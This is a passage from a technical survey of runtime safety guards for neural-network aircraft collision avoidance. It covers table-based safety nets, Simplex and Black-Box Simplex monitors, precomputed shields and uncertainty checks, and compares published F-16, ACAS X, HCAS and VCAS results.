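Coverage of 97.77% and 99.65% is much higher than the 57–70% agreement that Boniol and colleagues found in states that call for a turn, but the figures describe different networks, tables and sets of states.

Coverage counts every state, including the many in which the answer is clear of conflict. According to Damour and colleagues, the ACAS Xu table gives that answer in 95% of cases beyond 10,000 feet, but in only 15% within 5,000 feet. The first network that Boniol and colleagues tested was right in 97.76% of clear-of-conflict states and 57.44% of turning states. If those two rates were the same at every distance, its overall agreement would be

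$$0.95 \times 97.76\% + 0.05 \times 57.44\% \approx 96\%$$

beyond 10,000 feet, and

$$0.15 \times 97.76\% + 0.85 \times 57.44\% \approx 63\%$$

within 5,000 feet. The same network can look excellent or poor depending on which states are counted.

This cannot explain all of the HCAS result. Even if only 5% of HCAS states called for a turn and all the errors were in those states, the networks would still be right in 93% of them. The HCAS task is also much easier. An HCAS network has about 21,000 adjustable parameters to learn 53,792 states, all at the same speeds, while a prototype ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 for several million states at many speeds. Christensen and colleagues also tested the HCAS network on the same table it was trained on, whereas Boniol and colleagues may have compared the ACAS Xu network with a different version of its table.

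The networks' average error rate on VCAS, 2.23% of all states, could still mean frequent errors where a manoeuvre is needed. If 5% of states called for a manoeuvre and all the errors fell among them, the networks would be wrong in nearly half of those states. The safety net would correct these errors, but the system would then rely on stored entries in many of the encounters that call for a manoeuvre.

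### When the table itself is wrong

A safety net restores the table's answer, whether or not that answer is good. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten standard *Reluplex* properties on the tables themselves, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. They confirmed the failures in the original tables, so compression cannot be the cause.

Some of these failures may be due more to the properties than to the tables. One property forbids a strong turn when there is plenty of vertical separation. It was intended for cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and it holds in those cases. It fails when the previous advisory was a weak turn, which it was not meant to cover. Boniol and colleagues question whether the table or the list of properties should count as the correct specification. The practical argument for the table is that the standards bodies have already accepted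 it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) bases a certification argument on that acceptance.

Matching the table more closely does not necessarily reduce collisions. Julian and colleagues think their networks did slightly better than the table in simulation because the networks vary smoothly between the table's entries, while the table changes in steps. A safety net that rounds every state to the grid restores those steps and would probably remove any small advantage of the smoother network.

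## How does a monitor that simulates the next manoeuvre override a command?

In a look-ahead check, the monitor uses a model of how the aircraft move to simulate what would follow from a command. Unlike a safety net, it therefore doesn't need a table that holds the right answer.

### Why the switch has to come early

Many look-ahead checks build on the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple backup for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them.

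As with the wingman that is too close to turn away in time, the monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a safety rule. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a small rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with a maximum deceleration of $a_{\max}$, the rover needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}$$

to stop. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, that is 0.2 metres. The rover must also stop at least 0.2 metres short of any obstacle, and the designers allow one more centimetre for obstacles that stick out between the sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the backup can therefore guarantee safety only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

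The backup's recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Every tenth of a second, the monitor simulates one step under the network's command and switches to the backup if the rover would leave this region.

The guarantee therefore depends on a proof that the backup works from every state in the region. For a rover that can brake to a stop, the proof takes one line of algebra. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to end in something it can keep doing, such as circling clear of traffic. Engineers still treat the proof as essential. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the system as relying on a verified safe controller when the learned one can no longer be trusted.

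### Giving control back to the network

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the main controller. Phan and colleagues return control automatically, but only when the vehicle is well inside the recoverable region. Their rover must be at least 0.81 metres from any obstacle before the main controller takes over again. That distance includes a 0.4-metre margin, equal to how far the rover travels in five steps at top speed, to keep the monitor from switching back and forth.

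While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover does not execute. A training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The monitor switched to the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. Runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

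An agent trained behind a guard may fail to learn from the mistakes that the guard corrects, and depend on it more heavily in flight. In another test, on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some agents on the safe commands that replaced their bad ones. Each of these agents later proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the agents penalised for their own bad commands never did.

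Retraining the network does not weaken the guarantee, because the monitor checks every command it outputs. But the Neural Simplex Architecture still needs a verified backup, and it assumes the controllers have access to the full state of the system.

### Checking a plan instead of verifying the backup

If a system's motion and safety limits are both linear, engineers can calculate a safe backup controller and a switching rule directly. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, point out that no such direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which include aircraft. Their Black-Box Simplex therefore leaves both the main controller and the backup unverified. The monitor checks each complete plan before the aircraft starts to follow it, and keeps the last plan that passed.

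A plan here is a finite list of commands. If the aircraft reaches the end of the list, it repeats the last command indefinitely. The system moves from one state to the next according to a model,

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the state at step $i$, $u_i$ is the command and $w_i$ is a disturbance such as wind. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the limits, including the minimum distance between aircraft. A plan is *permanently safe* from a given state if following it, and then repeating its last command forever, keeps every later state admissible, whatever the disturbances.

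One cycle works like this:

1. **Propose.** The main controller proposes a single command.
2. **Extend.** The backup builds a plan that starts with this command and continues with its own, aiming for a safe ending.
3. **Simulate.** The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the model includes disturbances, it calculates the reachable set instead of a single path.
4. **Accept or keep.** If the monitor can show that the new plan is permanently safe, it stores that plan in place of the old one. If it can't, or if the check takes too long, it keeps the old one.
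5. **Execute.** The aircraft carries out the first command of the stored plan. The monitor removes that command from the list, unless it is the only one left, and the cycle begins again.

The aircraft executes the main controller's command unchanged when the monitor accepts the resulting plan. Otherwise, it takes the next step of a plan the monitor has already checked. The main controller regains control as soon as one of its commands leads to an acceptable plan.

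### The two theorems

The safety theorem guarantees that every state the system reaches is admissible, regardless of what the two controllers output, if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans.

The proof is by induction. It shows that at the beginning of every step, the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state.

- At the start, this is true by assumption.
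- Suppose it is true at step $i$. The monitor either keeps that plan or replaces it with another permanently safe one, so the stored plan is still permanently safe from $x_i$.
- The aircraft executes the first command. Because the plan allows for every disturbance, the next state $x_{i+1}$ is admissible, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there.
- The claim is therefore true at step $i+1$, and so at every step.

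Neither controller appears in the argument except as a source of suggestions, which is why nobody has to verify them.

On its own, this theorem is easy to satisfy. A monitor could reject every plan and leave the aircraft following its initial one forever. The transparency theorem therefore gives conditions under which the guard never interferes:

- In every state the system reaches, at least one permanently safe plan begins with the main controller's command.
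- The backup always finds such a plan if there is one.
- The monitor accepts every plan that is permanently safe.

If all three conditions hold, the backup produces an acceptable plan at every step, the monitor accepts it, and the aircraft executes the main controller's command. These conditions are much more demanding than those for safety, and a neural backup is unlikely to meet the second one perfectly. If a condition fails, the aircraft may follow its stored plan unnecessarily, which reduces performance but not safety.

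### The F-16 simulations

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the design on groups of simulated F-16s, using a main controller with no collision avoidance and the prototype ACAS Xu networks as the unverified backup. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, at the same altitude and a speed of 807 feet per second. The main controller sends each one straight towards a point beyond the opposite side, so without intervention they would all collide in the middle.

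The networks were designed for one ownship and one intruder. Sheikhi and colleagues had each aircraft run them against every other aircraft and reduce the results to a single advisory. The simulated F-16s also have to roll before they can turn, so they do not respond immediately as in Bak and Tran's analysis. Every two seconds, the monitor checks that:

- no aircraft stalls or leaves the limits of the flight model;
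- every pair keeps the required distance throughout the plan;
- at the end, each aircraft is banked at less than 15 degrees, and every pair has been moving apart for several seconds.

The last check replaces an infinitely long simulation. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the square of the distance between them is an upward-opening parabola in time, so once the distance starts increasing, it never decreases again. This reasoning is exact only for straight flight. An aircraft banked at 15 degrees at this speed still turns at about 0.6 degrees per second, so the autopilot has to level the wings promptly.

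In the initial permanently safe plan, all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles. The required separation is 1,500 feet, three times the horizontal limit for an NMAC.

| Number of aircraft | Diameter of starting circle | Minimum separation with the networks but no guard | Minimum separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
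| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone caused a near mid-air collision (NMAC), but they kept the aircraft apart when the monitor checked their plans. In a test with seven aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 277 feet of each other. The monitor prevented this with required distances of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet. Engineers can change the required distance by changing one number in the monitor, whereas to change it in the networks they would have to recompute the table and retrain the networks.

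With four aircraft, the guard reduced the separation from 5,342 to 1,600 feet, but both distances satisfy the requirement. Without the guard, the networks pushed the aircraft far off their routes to gain more separation than required. With it, the aircraft flew closer to the main controller's straight-line routes, and the guard intervened only as much as necessary. This matters in service because people stop using a guard that interferes too often. Hobbs and colleagues report that during development of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

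This method leaves a thinner margin. A separation of 1,500.5 feet exceeds the requirement by only six inches, which is possible only because the monitor's model exactly matched the simulated world. In real flight, the useful margin would be the 1,000 feet between the requirement and an NMAC. The tests cover only a few symmetrical starting positions, so they show that the method can handle a complicated encounter but don't measure how often it would intervene in ordinary traffic.

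Computing time could also limit the number of aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft. In two seconds, one processor could therefore simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for each of 15. An aircraft on the 90,000-foot circle takes 56 seconds to reach the centre, so a plan that covers the whole crossing would need faster code or several processors. If the monitor runs out of time, it keeps the stored plan, which is safe, but the aircraft will make little progress if this happens often.

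Large groups pose another difficulty, which Sheikhi and colleagues studied with simulated robots. In the basic design, a conflict between two robots sends every robot back to its stored plan. With 13 robots, none reached its target. The researchers then had the monitor return robots to their stored plans one at a time until the combined plan passed the check. This raised the success rate to 94%, but with 16 robots it was only 59%. They did not test this change on the aircraft.

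### What the theorem guarantees against an attacker

The safety theorem holds for any output of the network, whether a bad output comes from a flaw in training, a small disturbance in data that only the network receives, or tampering with the network itself. The monitor keeps the aircraft safe as long as it has the true state and a correct model, and the aircraft carries out the approved command. This also holds if the controller produces no output, because the monitor then continues with the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash the monitor.

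An attacker who controls the network's output could still disrupt the flight by making every proposal fail the check. The aircraft would then follow its stored plan to the end and repeat the last command. In the F-16 study, the aircraft might circle indefinitely, which counts as permanently safe because the model does not include fuel.

The theorem does not guarantee safety if the reported state $x_i$ is wrong by more than the monitor allows for. Every step of the proof starts from $x_i$, and a plan that is safe from the reported position may be unsafe from the real one.

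### When there is no safe plan to start from

The proof also requires a permanently safe plan before the first cycle. This was easy to provide in the F-16 study, where the aircraft started miles apart, but may be impossible when the system detects an intruder late. Suppose an intruder first appears 8,000 feet away, as in an example from Clavière and colleagues, and the two aircraft are about six seconds from meeting head on. Even if the ownship immediately began turning at 3 degrees per second, they would pass just under 700 feet apart. That avoids an NMAC, but no turn at this rate could meet a 1,500-foot requirement. The theorem would not apply, and the monitor would need a separate rule for choosing the least bad option.

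### How accurate the model has to be

At 807 feet per second, an aircraft needs a bank of about 53 degrees to turn at 3 degrees per second. If rolling into this bank delays the turn by one second and the monitor's model omits the delay, then after ten seconds the aircraft will have moved about 385 feet less to the side than the monitor predicted. That error is more than three quarters of the 500-foot NMAC limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that such predictions become less reliable the further ahead the monitor simulates. A shorter plan reduces the error but gives the aircraft less time to reach a safe ending.

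Flight tests suggest that the models can be good enough for some purposes. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a related guard on a modified F-16. The guard continuously simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the guard gradually mixes the backup's command into the pilot's, and at the limit the backup has full control. This avoids the abrupt switch of the Simplex design. In fourteen scenarios over five flights, the guard kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. However, the limits were all set in advance, and no test involved avoiding another aircraft.

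### An intruder that does not follow the plan

The most serious objection to using Black-Box Simplex for collision avoidance is that the intruder may not follow the plan. In the F-16 study, each plan contains commands for all the aircraft, and a central monitor can make them all comply. The step-by-step safety proof depends on this compliance. A real intruder may have no compatible equipment, or its pilot may decide to do something else. If it turns when the plan requires it to fly straight, the stored plan may no longer be safe.

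The theorem can still apply if the model treats the intruder's motion as a disturbance, but then the plan has to work for everything the intruder might do. An intruder flying at 807 feet per second that can turn at 3 degrees per second could be about 2,100 feet to either side of its original course after ten seconds, and 7,700 feet after twenty. The ownship's stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it can't respond to what the intruder actually does. The monitor may find a better plan two seconds later, but the guarantee requires the current one to be safe even if it never does. In close encounters, there may be no plan that passes this check.

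Assuming that the intruder flies straight would make safe plans much easier to find, but the guarantee would then not cover turning intruders, which caused far more collisions in Sheikhi and Bak's simulations.

Another approach is to look for a strategy instead of a fixed plan. A strategy can respond to the intruder's latest move, so it can succeed where no single fixed plan would. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, model an encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make independent decisions. The ownship has a winning strategy if it can avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC) whatever the intruder does within stated limits. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a strategy always exists for the climb and descent advisories of ACAS X, including when the intruder changes its own vertical speed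 or direction.

Their proofs require a limit on how hard the intruder can manoeuvre. They note that no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the ownship. Any monitor, however it chooses its commands, can therefore offer a guarantee only for intruders within the limits it assumes.

The alternative is to get the other aircraft to cooperate. *A distributed simplex architecture for multi-agent systems* would remove the need for a central monitor by giving each member of a group its own, but the scheme does not cover an intruder without one. The US Air Force also took a cooperative approach with its Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which used no neural network. According to Lockheed Martin (2003), the system calculated paths six seconds ahead and took over if the pilot did not act in time. Two equipped aircraft exchanged data and coordinated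 their escape. To avoid an aircraft without the system, the fighter had to detect it with its own sensor, such as radar.

The ground collision version entered service on F-16s in 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. AFRL's combined system for ground and mid-air collisions passed a flight test programme in 2017, but AFRL could not put it into service because it lacked a suitable data link between aircraft. The ground version doesn't need a link because terrain does not move and the aircraft carries a map of it.

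## How does a shield decide which advisories are still safe?

A look-ahead check tests one plan at a time, so it can reject a safe advisory because the backup failed to find a plan that would have worked. A shield avoids this because it is computed in advance from every possible continuation. For each state, it lists the advisories after which the system can still keep the aircraft apart, whatever the intruder does within assumed limits. The network can choose any advisory on that list.

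### An illustration: two aircraft level at the same altitude

Suppose the ownship and the intruder are flying level at the same altitude, and their paths are about to cross. The pilot takes 5 seconds to respond to an advisory, then climbs or descends at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), a rate that ACAS X uses in its advisories. The aircraft need 100 feet of vertical separation at their closest approach. For simplicity, the ownship reaches its new vertical speed instantly, the intruder stays level, and all the data are correct.

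If the system advises a climb or descent $T$ seconds before closest approach, the separation will be $25(T-5)$ feet. The last safe moment to act is therefore

$$5 + \frac{100}{25} = 9 \text{ seconds}$$

before closest approach. With one advisory per second, the shield works like this:

| Time left | Separation if the system acts now | Advisories the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 375 ft | clear of conflict, climb, descend |
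| 10 s | 125 ft | clear of conflict, climb, descend |
| 9 s | 100 ft | climb, descend |
| 8 s | 75 ft | none is safe |

At 20 seconds, the shield leaves the whole decision to the network. At 9 seconds, it removes the "clear of conflict" advisory, because a second later even an immediate climb would gain only 75 feet. If the network then outputs a climb advisory, the shield must also block a reversal at 8 seconds, because a descent would come too late.

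### Working backwards from the collision states

Real encounters have too many variables for a one-line formula, so a computer usually finds the permitted advisories by working backwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a game. In each round, the environment makes a choice, the system responds with an action, and together these determine the next state. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

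A collision avoidance system can't see the intruder's next move before it gives its advice, so the version below lets the environment choose last. Let $\text{Next}(s,a)$ be all the states that could follow from state $s$ after advisory $a$. The calculation starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that are not collisions, and repeatedly removes states from which the system could be forced out of the set:

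$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for some } a,\ \text{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ contains exactly the states from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield permits these advisories:

$$\text{Shield}(s) = \{\, a : \text{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

In the illustration, the calculation eventually removes the state with 8 seconds left and no climb or descent under way, because every advisory there leads to a collision state. It keeps the 9-second state because a climb or descent can still avoid a collision. The shield doesn't permit "clear of conflict" in the 9-second state, however, because that advisory leads to the removed state.

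Bak and Tran also worked backwards, but followed only the advisories their networks would give. A shield considers every available advisory, so engineers don't have to recompute it when they retrain the network. The model of the environment can be coarse, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to include everything the real environment might do.

### Before or after the network chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. In the first, the shield gives the network a list of safe actions to choose from. In the second, the network chooses first, and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

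Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish pre-shields from post-shields. A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm a list of forbidden actions, so it needs an algorithm that can accept one. A post-shield replaces unsafe actions and works with any algorithm, but it needs a rule for picking the replacement, such as a fixed safe action, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the network scores highest.

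For a network that scores every advisory, this last rule makes the two designs equivalent in flight, because both issue the highest-scoring safe advisory. They can still differ during training, when the agent learns from what happens after each choice.

Neither design can guarantee safety once the permitted set is empty, as at 8 seconds in the illustration. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then sensibly permits only the least risky actions.

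### Verified safe regions for ACAS X

For climb and descent advisories, a shield could do much of its checking with a formula instead of a stored table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) derived a formula for where an intruder can be if a given advisory is to prevent an NMAC, assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant horizontal and vertical speed.

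Consider an advisory to climb. The pilot may respond in many ways, but one path is the lowest that still complies. Until the delay ends, the ownship accelerates downwards as hard as the model allows. It then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity until it reaches the required rate, and climbs at exactly that rate. Every other permitted response keeps it at or above this path. In a head-on encounter, an intruder at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $h$ is therefore safe if, at every moment $t$,

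$$|r - r_n(t)| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h - h_n(t) < -100$$

where $r_n(t)$ and $h_n(t)$ give the ownship's position along the lowest path, in feet. In other words, the intruder must always be either far enough to the side or far enough below. Jeannin and colleagues proved, with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, that there will be no NMAC if every advisory meets this kind of condition. They also showed how to reduce encounters at other angles to the head-on case.

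A flight computer can't check every moment one by one, so Jeannin and colleagues derived a second version that divides the region into a few cases with simple boundaries, and proved it equivalent to the first. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which revisits these proofs, notes that an actual controller could compute the second version quickly.

The formula also gives the condition for safely issuing no advisory. In the version with pilot delay, the system may show clear of conflict only if some advisory would still work after the pilot's delay plus the wait until the system can next issue one. With a pilot delay of 5 seconds, a wait of 1 second, and the simplified motion of the illustration, this condition matches the table above, allowing clear of conflict at 10 seconds but not at 9.

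The first version of the test was too strict for the ACAS X designers, because it required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or later advisories can still make it safe, which is very close to the definition of a shield.

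Comparing both tests with an ACAS X table of 648 billion states took about eight days on 480 processor cores. A counterexample was a state in which the table's advisory failed the test but another advisory passed. The strict test, applied to 196 billion of the states, found about 15 billion counterexamples. The safeable test found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

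In one of these, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing at only 90 feet per second. Both are descending, 300 feet apart in height. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. But even the strongest descent available, 2,500 feet per minute, is not fast enough to get clear, and by the time the pilot could follow a reversal, it would be too late. An immediate "do not descend" or "climb" would have worked, so a shield would have removed the table's advisory and kept those two.

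These counts don't measure how often ACAS X fails. They come from a development version of the table and weight rare states the same as common ones. The conditions are also sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a shield based on them would sometimes remove a safe advisory. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the table's grid points and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft.

### From the table to neural networks

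Julian and colleagues, and later Teuber and colleagues, used these regions to check neural networks before flight. Teuber and colleagues' check took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours per VCAS network and listed every region of unsafe advice for level intruders. They suggest such lists could help engineers retrain a network or build a fallback.

The check did not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, so even the two networks that passed could issue it for too long, which is the mistake the shield prevents at 9 seconds in the illustration. A runtime shield would have to check that advisory too.

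A tool called ModelPlex generates the formula that the check starts from, which describes the control decisions covered by the safety proof. Engineers originally used such formulas as runtime monitors. Checking one real state in flight is much easier than proving that a network satisfies the formula in every state, and it allows the use of a network that violates the formula in some states. The drawback is that the monitor must then work correctly on every flight.

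### Proving HCAS and VCAS safe, and repairing them

Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to know whether finished networks needed a guard at all. They worked forwards from the start of an encounter:

1. They divided the states into small cells, 653,600 for VCAS and 74.1 million for HCAS, with the smallest cells near a collision.
2. For each cell, a verification tool called ReluVal found every advisory that the network might give anywhere inside it.
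3. They moved each reachable cell forward by one second under each of those advisories, and marked every cell that the result touched. They also added intruders that might appear at the edge of the sensors' range.
4. They repeated this until they reached an NMAC or the set of marked cells stopped changing. If it settled without an NMAC, the network was safe for all later time, under the assumed motion.

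ReluVal needed 5.5 processor-hours for VCAS and 227 for HCAS. The method includes some states that the aircraft could never reach, so it can prove safety, but a collision it finds may not be possible.

Both systems passed under narrow assumptions. VCAS kept at least 390 feet of vertical separation from a level intruder when horizontal separation ran out. HCAS kept 1,046 feet of horizontal separation.

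Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for checking only separate instants, and Julian and Kochenderfer also used one-second steps. For HCAS, the margin is large enough to allow for movement between steps. The aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second, so the distance between them can shrink by at most 385 feet in a second. Every moment is within half a second of a checked one, so the true separation can't fall below about 850 feet.

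Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened the limits on how the aircraft move. When they let the ownship's acceleration in VCAS differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. At 6 feet per second squared, an NMAC became reachable.

HCAS was much less tolerant of relaxed assumptions. The original proof assumed exact turn rates and an intruder that never turned, and relaxing these assumptions even slightly made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer rebuilt the table with a smaller penalty for alerting and retrained the networks, which then passed verification with turn rates that varied by 0.2 degrees per second. The new networks alerted more often. A turn of 0.2 degrees per second is still very gentle, at one fifteenth the rate of a strong ACAS Xu advisory.

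A pilot delay of three seconds caused a different failure in VCAS. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude, so the network switches its advisory to a climb. The pilot, still behind, may now start the descent. The network can keep reversing its advisories until the aircraft meet.

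The repair was a rule applied online to the network's output. If the network was about to reverse its advice a second time, the system continued the previous advisory instead. With this rule, the analysis found no reachable NMAC. The rule acts like a small handwritten post-shield and needs no retraining, but it was based on a diagnosis of one particular failure and needed a separate proof that it worked. A computed shield would forbid only dangerous reversals, and would permit a second reversal if that was the only safe option.

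Repeated reversals also appeared when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. With these errors, HCAS failed the check and ReluVal took about a hundred times longer. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest the same kind of rule as a remedy but did not test it with position errors.

### What the guarantee costs

Which advisories a shield permits depends heavily on how the aircraft is assumed to move. In the illustration, replacing the instant climb with the more realistic quarter-gravity acceleration that Jeannin and colleagues assume moves the last safe moment from 9 seconds to about 10.6.

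The pilot's behaviour during the delay matters much more. One of the limits that Jeannin and colleagues tested lets the ownship accelerate the wrong way at half the force of gravity until the pilot responds. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond to a climb advisory, the ownship could by then be 200 feet below its starting height and descending at 80 feet per second. A single 1,500-foot-per-minute climb advisory would have to come about 45 seconds before closest approach to guarantee 100 feet of separation. Jeannin and colleagues concede that such behaviour may be unrealistic. A shield with this limit would start restricting the network long before most pilots saw a reason for it, causing nuisance alerts.

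Assumptions about the intruder have a similar effect. If the intruder in the illustration could climb or descend at 10 feet per second, a single advisory could guarantee 100 feet only if it came at least 15 seconds before closest approach:

$$25(T-5) - 10T = 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 15$$

If the intruder could match the ownship's 25 feet per second, no single advisory would be early enough. Julian and Kochenderfer found the same limit in HCAS, where they could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They note that their method generally can't guarantee escape from an intruder with as much control authority as the ownship. A designer can reduce alerts by assuming that the intruder maneuvers less aggressively, but the guarantee then covers fewer real encounters.

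Computation is another obstacle. The HCAS analysis fixed both speeds. Covering the full range of speeds in the ACAS Xu table would multiply the 74.1 million cells by 121, as with the safety net's boxes, to about 9 billion. At the same rate, ReluVal would need roughly three processor-years, which a large cluster could handle. But tracking a second intruder's position and heading on the same grid would take about 5 million billion cells, even with the speeds fixed.

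A shield computed on a grid is also a lookup table. Storing one bit for each of five advisories in 74.1 million cells takes 46 MB, and that covers only one value of the time to loss of vertical separation. The HCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer tested take 442 KB in total. Networks were meant to save memory, so formulas like those of Jeannin and colleagues look more practical for an aircraft, at least where the motion is simple enough for someone to derive them.

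### Shields in 2026

Recent work has reduced the computation shields need and made them easier to use, mostly on problems much smaller than an aircraft encounter. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano et al., 2026) adds limits on speed, acceleration and sharper changes of motion. To enforce these limits, the shield has to remember several past positions, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. It solves the simplest limits first and discards every history that fails them.

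In a simulation of a car approaching a wall, using a grid of about 57,000 positions, this method cut computing time from 48 to 19 seconds and memory from 2.5 GB to under 1 GB. With a slightly larger grid and a faster car, every method tested exceeded the one-minute limit. Because the tests ran on a laptop with such a short limit, the result shows how fast the problem grows more than where it becomes impossible.

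A shield can also accept a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the probability that each action will eventually lead to an unsafe state, and permits actions below a chosen threshold. Such a shield could ignore very unlikely intruder manoeuvres and so cause fewer nuisance alerts. But each calculation assumes that the safest possible actions follow, so the total risk can exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 5% and the network takes a new 5% risk at each of ten decisions, the total risk is about 40%. The probabilities also have to be right. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its model from new data, but the agent has to explore to collect that data, which can conflict with safety. For worst-case guarantees, Pranger and Könighofer's software can instead treat the environment as an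 opponent, which makes the shield more cautious again.

Pranger and Könighofer say that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning because the tools were hard to connect to ordinary training software and because shielding requires a formal model of the environment. Their software addresses the first problem, but they demonstrate it in small grid worlds. The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* reports the first use of shields for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

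The nearest examples from flight each involve a single vehicle. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, uses a shield that restricts a simulated hypersonic vehicle's throttle and angle of attack to keep it within its physical limits. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) applies a shield to a drone. It permits an action only if every state that could follow avoids obstacles and lies within a second reachable set, which depends on the drone's current state. The second check is reliable only if the current state is safe, so the shield has to run from launch. Neither these studies nor the car and grid-world experiments test a shield against another aircraft that can manoeuvre. For collision avoidance between aircraft, the strongest evidence is still the older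 work on ACAS X, HCAS and VCAS, in which researchers mostly used safe regions and reachable sets to check a system before flight, and did not run a computed shield during an encounter.

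## Can learned checks detect doubtful inputs or advice?

Shields and look-ahead checks need a model of how every aircraft may move, and the computation grows quickly with each additional intruder. For agents that keep dozens of aircraft apart, researchers have tried checks that take less computation and look for signs that the network's answer is unreliable in the current state. These learned checks use the network's own answers, or estimates learned in the same simulations, so they can't prove that an advisory is safe. But some of them may detect wrong input data, whereas the proofs for monitors and shields hold only if any error stays within a known limit.

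### Asking the network more than once

*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) adds such a check to an agent that controls the speed of aircraft on fixed routes. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft runs the same network and slows down, speeds up or holds its speed. Two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 3 nautical miles of each other, so the agent acts much earlier than ACAS X would.

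The safety module repeats each decision as follows:

1. It makes five copies of the input and adds a random error to every value, up to 10% of that value's range.
2. For each copy, it runs the network five times. In each run, every unit in two of the network's layers has a 20% chance of being switched off. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. If the answers vary a lot between runs, the network has probably had too little training on similar states.
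3. For each copy, it picks one of the five answers at random.
4. The five picked answers vote, and the aircraft follows the most common one.

Guo and colleagues trained the agent on the simplest of four route layouts in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. They then tested it on the other three without further training. The table gives the average number of aircraft that crossed the sector without a conflict, over 50 simulations:

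| Layout | Agent alone | Varied inputs only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

If the maximum was 30 aircraft, as seems likely, the full module cut the average number of aircraft in conflict from 5.4 to 2.4 in layout B, from 4.3 to 0.2 in C, and from 6.5 to 5.0 in D, which is still one aircraft in six. The module helped most in dense traffic, where the score in layout C rose from 18.80 to 29.20.

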